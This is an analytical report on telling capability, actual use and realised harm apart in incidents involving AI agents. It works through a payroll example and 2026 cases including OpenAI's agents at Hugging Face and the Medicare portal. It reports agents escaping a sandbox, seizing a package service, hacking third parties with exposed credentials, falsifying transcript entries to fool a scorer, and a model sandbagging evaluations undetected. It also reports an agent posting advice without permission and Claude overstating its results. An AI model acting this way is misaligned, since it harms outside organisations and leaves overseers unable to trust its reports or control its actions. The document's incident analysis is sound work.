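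The assumption of full effort can fail because the tester stops too soon. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A tester who ended every run after five hours would have recorded 0 successes out of 12 instead of 12 out of 12. AISI also describes its results as a minimum, since better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

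The same caution applies to tests that models still fail. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the hardest challenges in its FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware. This is useful evidence of how the models perform on those challenges with the tools and time Irregular allowed, but not of what they could do with more. A model might also hold back deliberately. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations undetected when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring.

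Testers can also miss a success. In the July runs, AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the earliest unsanctioned actions. If the agents had sent less data, or sent it less conspicuously, AISI might have recorded no unsanctioned actions. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, so earlier clean results are uncertain too.

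A test can be easier than real use in some ways and harder in others. Zero Energy had no staff to stop an intruder, which made the models' task easier, but it lacked the old and forgotten systems that make many real networks easier to attack. For an inability argument, the important differences are those that made success harder in the test than it would be in use. If the mail assistant later received a better model, a longer memory or a new tool, the company would need to repeat the test.

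Experts' predictions do not reliably fill these gaps. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did.

Developers may decide that they can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI concluded from recent evaluations of Astra and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". This claim is weaker than saying that Astra has those capabilities, and it requires less evidence. It may still be enough for a safety decision, because a developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability has to base its case for safety on something else, such as safeguards.

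### Sampling and enforced boundaries

These difficulties all arise because the tester is sampling the behaviour of a model that may respond differently to the next message. An enforced boundary does not depend on how the model responds. If the company withdraws the payroll token, and the assistant has no other credential that payroll accepts, the payroll system will refuse the assistant's requests, whatever persuaded it to send them. In that case, a correct reading of the access rules, with one request to confirm that the payroll system applies them, is better evidence than 299 failed attacks.

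The boundary has to exist and cover every route, and designers can be wrong about both. AISI built Zero Energy with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Even so, the router error let the models connect to internal services that they were supposed to reach only after breaking into other machines. Testers should therefore attack a boundary as well as read its settings. A successful attack usually reveals a specific fault that somebody can repair, whereas a model that obeys one planted instruction in a hundred may have no such fault.

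Some unwanted acts use the same access that the agent needs for its job. If the company wants its assistant to answer employees' questions about their own pay, it cannot block all payroll requests. The payroll system could instead require proof of who is asking, which the assistant can pass on but not alter, and return only that person's record. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this kind, which limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling it. The company would then not need hundreds of trials to show that a message from one employee cannot make the assistant fetch another's bank details. It would still need them to estimate how often the assistant sends a correctly fetched record to the wrong address.

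## Actual use: showing that access took place

If the company finds the payslip program's token in the mail assistant's settings in June, withdrawing the token protects payroll from then on. The company still has to find out what the assistant did with the token before June, and it can't learn that from its access rules or from tests, however many it runs.

Actual use requires a real system rather than a test target. An evaluation can become actual use if the agent leaves the test target and someone else's system acts on its requests, as happened when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers in July 2026.

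Suppose an investigator wants to show that the mail assistant requested payroll records on 3 March and received forty of them. The investigator needs evidence that the request occurred, that payroll acted on it, that the mail assistant sent it, and that the surviving records are complete enough to show what else happened.

Even within one system, a log can record a successful request when no protected data was returned. A payroll system's web server might log forty successful page requests when every page contained only the words "You do not have permission". The payroll program's own log would show whether the pages contained that message or salaries.

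Attribution can be partial. An investigator may be able to show that software rather than a person sent the request without knowing whose software it was. Even an investigator who knows the owner may not know which run of the agent sent the request, or whether anyone told the agent to send it.

Completeness matters most for claims about the limits of an event. One reliable log entry is enough to show that the assistant read a record, but the claim that it read only forty records also covers every other request it could have made, including any questions it sent to the personnel department's reporting program.

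### What two existing scales measure

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities to tell federal agencies which software flaws to repair first. In its guidance, CISA calls a flaw exploitable if an attacker could take advantage of it, but exploited only if there is reliable evidence that somebody ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission.

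CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, including those where the attacker's code does nothing because the target isn't vulnerable or is a decoy. It does not count scanning the internet for vulnerable systems, security research, or a proof of concept, which is code written to show that a flaw can be exploited.

CISA's definition of "exploited" includes failed attempts, so it covers more than actual use. It also excludes some actual use, such as a mail assistant reading payroll data with a valid token, which involves no malicious code or software flaw. Both choices suit a catalogue for prioritising repairs. A flaw that attackers are already trying to use is urgent even if they haven't succeeded.

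MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS grades a technique as feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. For example, planting instructions in email would be graded feasible if it worked in a laboratory study. If one criminal then used it successfully against one company, the grade would rise to realized, and that grade would apply to the technique against any target.

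The grade describes a technique, so it can't show whether anyone entered a particular system. If ATLAS raises a technique from demonstrated to realized, the company has more reason to read its payroll log, but it must still read the log to find out whether access took place. The lack of a grade doesn't rule out access either. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the company's package service, which no catalogue could have listed at the time.

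### Three views of the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion into the company's systems. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model was involved. The company was still working out whether the agents had affected customer data.

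A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its main figures of about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face rebuilt these actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, then matched them to its own platform's logs. Most of the actions failed, according to the company's account in Fortune (2026), so a report of "17,600 accesses" would greatly overstate the access. The figure also isn't a count of all attempts, because it covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

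OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, the records of its package service and its own security alerts. Some of this evidence was weeks old. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board. It also reports that on-call staff advised against stopping the run. On 5 July, responders found an administrator-level compromise of the package service. They rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed two days later. When Hugging Face announced that its systems had been intruded upon, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask about OpenAI's own data.

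The two investigations connected on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials found in the agents' outside storage account. OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026) observes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI found out it was responsible.

OpenAI says more cautiously that the matching credentials made it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The caution was justified, because two attackers can steal the same credential. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. The account was also weak evidence by itself, since its login details had leaked on a public website and anyone could have used them. The server's name is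 much harder to explain unless the attack came through OpenAI, and the three matches together make coincidence unlikely.

A third investigation examined what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

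| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Its platform's logs and logs from the agents' outside sandbox | Transcripts, package-service records, security alerts | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board |
| Main period | 9–13 July | 20 April–20 July | 7–13 July |
| Best placed to show | Which requests its systems acted on | Which models and runs sent them | How the agents coordinated and reasoned |

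### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face's timeline covers the July intrusion, not everything that OpenAI's agents did on the platform, so a reader who had only the timeline would wrongly conclude that the agents first used the platform without permission in July. OpenAI found earlier cases. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload used exposed user tokens to write a file to a user's repository and to set up a relay to the wider internet. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, so its absence from the timeline isn't an error.

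The start date of the July attack also depends on what an investigator counts as part of it. The actions Hugging Face lists begin on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face presumably counts preparation in the outside sandbox.

The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the evaluation's solutions, a reasonable inference from server logs, which record what an agent requested but not why. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants who joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. When the classifiers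 had to choose a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of the participants and solutions or other agents' work for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail and consider the two motives hard to separate.

Even a simple count can vary between accounts. OpenAI reports the discovery of 14 user credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues report the discovery of two in what appears to be the same event. Neither account explains the difference, which could matter a great deal to the users concerned.

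Attributing actions to particular agents was also difficult. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to an internal OpenAI research model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, but cannot rule out a small contribution from other models. The agents chose their own names on the message board, and impersonation became enough of a problem that they devised a way to sign their messages. Because a name on a message is weak evidence of who wrote it, the investigators traced messages back to the transcripts of the agents that sent them.

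They also used this tracing to estimate how complete their records were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, however, so they estimated that their records contained a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. If they had matched 92 messages, for example, the 95 per cent Wilson interval would run from about 85 to 96 per cent.

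A larger limitation is that the check could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face by itself and never visited the message board. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the board, and the sample came from the board too, so such an agent could be missing from both. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI chose for signs of intrusion, partly covers this gap.

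### Falsified entries in the agents' transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent. These entries showed a command or result that differed from what had really happened. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts. The investigators rarely saw reasoning about deceiving human readers, and what they saw was weak.

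All the falsified entries the search found were small tests and easy to spot, but a search is more likely to find entries like these. If it caught only half of the affected transcripts, the true share would be about 15 per cent. Nobody can measure how many it caught, because nobody has an independent list of false entries. The agents also wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, and a model that didn't would be harder to catch.

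OpenAI stores its master transcripts outside the agents' containers, and the investigators found no case in which an agent edited one afterwards. Storing transcripts separately protects them only from later changes. Here, some agents had taken control of part of the software that runs commands and returns the results, so the entry was already false when it was stored. A company that keeps its harness's records out of the agent's reach should therefore also check whether the agent can alter what goes into them.

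The altered outputs are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts could be correct if the graders and monitors use a different log, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in its report.

The transcripts remain useful because the falsification method required preparatory steps that appeared in the transcript, and it couldn't give the agent any output that the transcript lacked. An investigator who doubts an entry can also compare it with Hugging Face's server logs.

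The message board is a less independent check because OpenAI copied its contents from the package service on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to that service. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw no attempt succeed, and they consider significant changes unlikely.

### What "we found no evidence of access" means

Organisations often report that they found no evidence of access. They can say this after a thorough search or without searching at all. The statement's value depends on which records the organisation examined, what period they cover, and whether access would have left a trace that the reviewers could recognise.

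In the payroll example, three reviewers could truthfully report that they found no evidence of the mail assistant's forty requests, each for a different reason. The first might search the payroll log for the assistant's name, but the requests are logged under the payslip program's name because the assistant used that program's token. The second might review the log on 10 June, when it goes back only 90 days, to 12 March, and no longer includes the requests of 3 March. The third might have a complete log that records changes to payroll but not reads.

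A simple calculation shows how much the search matters. Let *a* be the probability of access as the investigator judges it beforehand, and *d* the probability that the search would detect access if it had occurred. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of access after finding nothing is:

a(1 − d) / (a(1 − d) + 1 − a)

Suppose the investigator starts with a probability of 30 per cent.

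| Chance that the search would detect access | Probability of access after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 0% | 30% |

The starting figure is a judgement, and other investigators may choose a different one. But a search that could not have detected the access leaves any starting figure unchanged.

The same reasoning applies to the false software image in OpenAI's package cache. OpenAI confirmed that an agent had put it there but found no evidence that any workload had run it.

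It is unclear whether OpenAI would have noticed if the false image had run. Fetching an image normally leaves an entry in the package service's log, but agents later controlled that service, and OpenAI does not specify which logs it checked. Wijk and colleagues provide some separate evidence that the image did not run. They describe agents experimenting with ways to get the package service to deliver modified targets, and never saw them succeed. The agents usually announced their breakthroughs on the message board, so a success would probably have left a message. Together, the two accounts support saying that the agent put a false image in place and that nobody has found that it ran, but not that it never ran.

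Hugging Face's first disclosure made claims of different strength. It reported finding no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets, but it reported verifying that its container images and published packages were clean. Verification is the stronger claim if it means comparing the files with known good copies, because that comparison would reveal a changed file even if every log were missing. The company doesn't describe its method. It made neither claim about customer data because its assessment was unfinished. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls this the correct level of certainty for a first notice, and notes that the July reconstruction later added detail about internal access and customer content.

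### Access that no affected organisation noticed

In October 2026, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that AI agents had entered the live systems of Indian organisations. AI providers had told the agency that agents under research and evaluation had gone beyond their assigned tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026), the agents used credentials left exposed in code and settings, and cloud roles with overly broad permissions, to read business records that included personal data.

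Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026) reports that none of the affected organisations had detected the access. Every case became known when the AI provider reviewed its own records and disclosed it. *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (Aryan, 2026) instead reports that most of the targeted companies were unaware. On either account, several organisations could have truthfully but misleadingly stated in September that they had no evidence of unauthorised access.

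Aryan quotes Rajesh Chhabra of the security firm Acronis, who says that an intruder with working credentials or excessive permissions can get in without setting off alarms. His firm sells protection against such attacks, but his point is sound, because nothing obvious marks a request with a valid token as suspicious.

The advisory's first group of incidents includes only cases that providers disclosed, so it would omit an intrusion that the victim discovered and the provider overlooked. The advisory therefore doesn't show that victims never notice agents. Hugging Face did detect the agents that intruded, although they left far more to detect, including thousands of failed actions. No one can calculate from these cases how often such access happens, because no one knows how many incidents both sides have missed.

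CERT-In recommends keeping logs for at least 180 days. If the company had done so, the payroll log it reviewed on 10 June would have gone back to 12 December and included the requests of 3 March. The company would still have needed a reason to look at them, such as a call from the assistant's provider.

### The dispute over Anthropic's espionage report

When a provider is the main source of evidence, outsiders have to decide how far to rely on its account. This problem arose in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It reported that a group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic estimated that the agent had done 80 to 90 per cent of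 the work.

Several security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that they could not check this because the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are details, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Others doubted that the agent had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed, and pointed out that a company selling AI benefits from reports of how capable its AI is. Soon after publication, Anthropic also corrected the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

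There is also a reasonable case for Anthropic. It stated that it had banned the accounts, notified affected organisations where appropriate and coordinated with the authorities, so those best able to check the claim may have been able to do so privately. Public details can identify victims or help attackers avoid detection next time. The attackers also relied largely on common, freely available tools, whose traces would have matched much unrelated activity. The report also said that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, which made the agent look less impressive.

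Anthropic's evidence is probably strongest on whether Claude took part, because the requests passed through Anthropic's own service. Given its finding about false credentials, Anthropic could not establish from Claude's statements alone that an intrusion had succeeded. It reported validating a handful of intrusions, but didn't give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the work. It could also have missed anything the attackers did without Claude, which makes the 80 to 90 per cent figure hard to assess. The attribution to the Chinese state is hardest to check, because the public report omits the evidence for it. The critics are right that outsiders cannot verify these claims, but the missing indicators are not evidence that the intrusions didn't happen.

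## Realised harm: exposure, disclosure, misuse and loss

Once an investigator has shown that the mail assistant received forty payroll records on 3 March, the forty employees will want to know whether they have lost anything. That depends on where the records went next, who looked at them and what those people did.

Suppose the assistant's email to the supplier, with the bank details in it, arrived in a mailbox that the supplier's staff share.

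| Claim | In the payroll example | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: an unauthorised person could have seen the data | Twelve people could open the mailbox for two weeks | The mailbox's access settings and the dates they applied |
| Disclosure: an unauthorised person did see or receive it | One clerk opened the email | The mail system's record, or the clerk's own account |
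| Misuse: someone used it for a purpose the owner had not allowed | The clerk used one employee's details to pose as her | The forged request, and a link between it and the email |
| Loss: somebody became worse off | She lost a month's salary | Her bank statement, and evidence that the forged request caused the loss |

Exposure lasts for a period of time, and it occurs even if nobody looks at the data. A report of exposure should therefore state how many people could have seen the data and for how long. If twelve people could have seen it, the report should not describe them as twelve readers.

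Agents complicate disclosure because software may be the only thing that reads a record. The record then usually stays in the agent's transcript, where the operator's staff or the model's provider may read it later. An investigator has to find out who holds the transcript and who has opened it.

Misuse and loss can each occur without the other. A bank may stop a fraud before the victim loses money. If the assistant accidentally deleted the only copy of a payslip, an employee could lose money even though no one had used her data.

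It is often hard to link a loss to a particular disclosure. Suppose an AI assistant sends an email disclosing forty employees' bank details from payroll, and 2 per cent of people suffer bank fraud in any year. Even without the email, the chance that at least one of the forty would suffer fraud in the following year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. One fraud that year is therefore weak evidence that the email caused it. Three would be stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce three or more only about 5 per cent of the time. Including an invented employee in the payroll records would provide better evidence, because any attempt to use that employee's account number would show that the details came from payroll.

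### Losses to organisations

An organisation can suffer a loss even if nobody misuses personal data. A service may stop working, and staff may spend weeks investigating and repairing it. The main US computer crime statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as revenue lost because a service was interrupted.

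Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches, including a 2024 attack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service. The attack exposed personal and health information about some 12.9 million people, and its scale eventually forced the company into administration, a form of insolvency. The insolvency was a realised loss for MediSecure, but it doesn't show how many of those people lost anything.

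The time and money an organisation spends on an incident also depend on how it chooses to respond. A company can lose a week's work to a false alarm and spend nothing on a real intrusion that it ignores. Reports should therefore list this time and money separately from harm to the people whose data was involved.

### Where four rules draw the line

Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. If the mail assistant read the forty records without authorisation, that is a breach even if the records were never passed on, misused or lost. The company must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, and it must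 generally tell the employees if that risk is high.

The GDPR may also treat some exposures as disclosures. Article 4(2) lists "otherwise making available" as a form of disclosure, so a lawyer could argue that the company disclosed the records by leaving them where unauthorised staff could open them.

The US rule on health data, 45 CFR 164.402, deals with uncertainty by assigning the burden of proof. It covers any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of protected health information that the privacy rules do not permit. With three narrow exceptions, it presumes a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a low probability of compromise. The organisation must assess at least four factors:

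- what the information contains, and how easily someone could identify the patients
- who used or received it without authorisation
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk, for example by getting the data back

Under this presumption, missing logs count against a hospital, because without a record of who opened a file, it will struggle to show that nobody opened it.

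The EU AI Act sets a higher threshold. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reading a confidential file does not meet this definition by itself, but it may breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

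*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses separate terms for actual and possible harm. It calls an event an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an AI hazard if the event could plausibly lead to an incident. Its list of harms resembles the AI Act's, but also includes reversible disruption of infrastructure and less serious harm to property.

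Courts have also had to decide whether fear of misuse is itself a loss. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that such fear can amount to damage that a person may claim compensation for. A month later, it ruled on a case in which a German shop had handed one customer's paperwork to another and recovered it within about half an hour. The court held that fear is not enough if it is established that the recipient never learned what the papers contained. Compensation for fear can therefore depend on whether the information was disclosed or only exposed.

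### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). EconoTimes dates the event to 18 June, while Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts it in the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

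OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, in an email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent had then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

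These statements establish actual use, disclosure of non-public material and a change to the server, though the extent of the change is less clear. OpenAI's email mentions one test file, but EconoTimes reports that Services Australia said the agent wrote "files". The agency may be including files that OpenAI left out, or the plural may be loose wording.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports the stronger claim that no personal health records or sensitive data were accessed. Whether that claim is justified depends on what the server held and which other systems it could reach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the portal non-sensitive and said in September that the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the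 network. Both points support OpenAI's conclusion, but EconoTimes reports that the investigation was still under way in November.

Even aggregate statistics can reveal something about one person if the group is small enough, as the averages did with Ana's salary. Investigators would need to check the smallest groups in the non-public files before ruling out any disclosure about individuals.

The agency suffered a loss because it had to investigate and repair the system. Information Age reports that the agency's security staff began checking OpenAI's claim on 14 September, analysts worked on it overnight, and penetration testers helped confirm the flaw the next day. The government also set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform. Some of this work was overdue, because the portal was an old system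 with a flaw that another intruder might have found. Counting the whole cost of replacing it as harm done by the agent would therefore overstate the loss.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as "relatively minor" and the entry as "unauthorised". Both can be true, because an entry made without permission may do little harm. The lack of a criminal case doesn't show how much harm occurred. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

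### Meta's internal exposure

In March 2026, a Meta engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an AI agent analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without permission. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which relies on a report in The Information, states that an employee followed the advice and exposed large amounts of sensitive company and user data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours.

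The agent itself may never have accessed the data. Nik Kairinos of RAIDS AI, a company that sells AI safety monitoring, points out that the agent needed only a person who trusted its answer, not privileged access. Investigators who searched only for the agent's data requests could therefore have missed its part in the exposure.

Meta told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". This could mean that no unauthorised engineer opened the data, which would be exposure without disclosure, or that some did but did nothing improper with it, which would be disclosure without known misuse. ITPro does not report which Meta meant. Comparing a log of every read during the two hours with the list of engineers allowed to see the data could show which happened.

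Meta rated the event "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. That rating is compatible with its statement that nothing was mishandled if the scale accounts for what could have happened, as severity scales often do. The rating doesn't establish that any loss occurred, nor does the statement establish that nobody looked at the exposed information.

### An outage caused by agents

Shortly before the intrusion into Hugging Face, the agents that had compromised OpenAI's package service also caused an outage of the service. The outage began late on 4 July, and OpenAI attributes it to the volume of the agents' activity. OpenAI's responders took the service offline the next day.

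The outage was a realised harm to availability, and the agents needed no personal data to cause it. Their activity brought the service down, and OpenAI's decision to contain the compromise kept it down longer. To measure the loss, OpenAI would need to count the research jobs that failed or waited, the hours staff spent on repairs, and any work they had to repeat.

OpenAI states that the activity it investigated had no impact on customer data, product functionality or availability. This statement is consistent with the outage if "availability" refers only to OpenAI's products. A customer could reasonably conclude from it that ChatGPT kept working, but not that the agents caused no disruption elsewhere.

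### The same events under different rules

The next table applies each rule to the reported facts as if the rule covered the organisation concerned, though often it would not. For example, EU rules may not apply in Australia, and rules for hospitals would not apply to Meta. The last row covers the Indian cases that CERT-In disclosed in October. iAfrica emphasises that agents did read personal data in those cases.

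| Event | GDPR breach | US health-data breach | AI Act serious incident | OECD category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | No, unless personal data turns up | No, unless patients' information turns up | No listed outcome reported | Probably a hazard |
| Meta exposure | Probably, if making data available counts as disclosure | Presumed, if these had been health records | Arguable, through data protection law | Incident if it breached that law, otherwise a hazard |
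| OpenAI outage | No personal data reported | No health information reported | No | Probably a hazard |
| Indian organisations | Yes | Presumed, if these had been health records | Arguable, through data protection law | Incident if it breached that law, otherwise a hazard |

The outage was the clearest loss of service, but it probably meets none of the three legal definitions. Those definitions cover harm to people's data, health and rights, and to infrastructure the public relies on, whereas a company's internal package service is mostly the company's own concern. The classification of the Medicare case depends on a finding that could still change. If investigators discovered one patient's record among the files the agent read, the first two answers in that case's row would change, even though the agent's actions would be the same.

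Public databases use other thresholds. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare event, an intrusion with no known loss to individuals, as Incident 1707. It also lists a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the government, which contained allegedly AI-generated citations. Deloitte refunded part of its $439,000 fee. Each counts as one incident in the total, although the second involved a faulty document rather than an intrusion.

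The threshold for counting an incident can greatly change the total. Australia's national audit office (ANAO) gives 6,042 privacy incidents at Services Australia from 2022–23 to 2024–25, but only 89 notifiable data breaches, which under Australian law are generally those likely to cause serious harm. If both figures cover the same years, about 1.5 per cent of the incidents were notifiable. Either figure could mislead a reader who didn't know which threshold applied.

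### The dispute over near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because a safeguard or luck prevented it. People who want companies to report near misses argue that a count of realised harm stays at zero until it is too late. OpenAI's chronology contains good examples. On 8 May, an agent in a training run could not open the online files that its spreadsheet task required. It tried to reach the internet by attacking the package service, but the attack failed and nobody lost anything. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded with the same general kind of attack, partly by using information they had shared with one another. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

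Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, in events that closely paralleled those leading to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters reported it, so outsiders could not learn from it before then. In its response, quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI accepted that it needed to expand its disclosure practices. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (unintended behaviour by AI) during training, evaluation and deployment.

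Opponents of broad reporting reply that these examples benefit from hindsight. Nobody would remember the failed attack of 8 May if nothing had followed, and a company would have to report many failed attempts without consequence to be sure of including the few that mattered. The review that uncovered the Medicare case covered "billions" of agent runs, according to Information Age. If one run in a million contained a blocked attempt to get around a restriction, every billion runs would produce a thousand reports.

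Someone also has to read those reports. OpenAI's single email about the Medicare portal went unnoticed in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. Many notices about harmless failures would make the one that needed action even harder to find.

Totals that count possible harm along with actual harm are also hard to interpret. The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) describes about four hours of failed uploads, with no reported harm beyond inconvenience. ITPro cites a survey by SailPoint, which sells identity-security software, in which 39 per cent of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems. That figure counts respondents rather than events, and it doesn't show how many of them lost anything. A company that searches its records carefully will also find more near misses than one that never looks, so ranking companies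 by their totals would favour those that don't search.

The opponents are right about totals, but that doesn't justify leaving individual events unreported. A narrower definition of a near miss would remove much of the excess. An unused payroll token is a weakness that the company should fix. If the assistant tries the token and the payroll system rejects it, that is a near miss, because a safeguard stopped an actual attempt. A regulator might still reasonably ask for individual reports only of attempts that crossed a stated limit or got past at least one safeguard, and accept yearly counts of the rest.

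Australia has not yet decided where to set the threshold. The review that followed the Medicare case recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of "misaligned behaviour" and of cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes points out that the recommendation does not itself create a duty to report. According to Head Topics, companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, which would reduce their incentive to keep near misses quiet.

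### Reporting capability, use and harm separately

One proposed compromise is to report capability, use and harm on separate lines, which would show near misses without inflating the count of harm. The three cases would be reported as follows.

| Case | Capability | Use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | The agent could run instructions on the server without an account | It read non-public files and wrote at least one | No access to individuals' records found; investigation and repair costs |
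| Meta exposure | Unauthorised engineers could see user data for over two hours | Not publicly established | Meta denies that user data was mishandled |
| OpenAI outage | Agents had administrator control of the package service | They ran commands on it and kept it under heavy load | The service went down on 4 July, and repairs followed |

The form works well for the Medicare case because it lists the serious intrusion and the limited known harm separately instead of combining them into one rating. It also shows that the outage was the smallest part of what went wrong at OpenAI. Reported alone, the outage would have looked like a routine technical fault, but the capability line would have shown that agents controlled a service that other safeguards depended on.

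The Meta case fits the form less well because the engineers had the capability and the agent contributed bad advice, which the form has no line for. The form therefore needs to record who could act, who acted, and how the AI system contributed. It also needs to distinguish "none" from "not known", since an empty harm line could mean either.

Failed attempts are also hard to classify. The attack of 8 May did not demonstrate a capability to reach the internet or successfully use one. Leaving it off the form would hide the kind of event that supporters of near-miss reporting care about, so the use line should include attempts and mark them as failed. Readers should not add the three lines together, because the Medicare intrusion appears on all of them but is one event.

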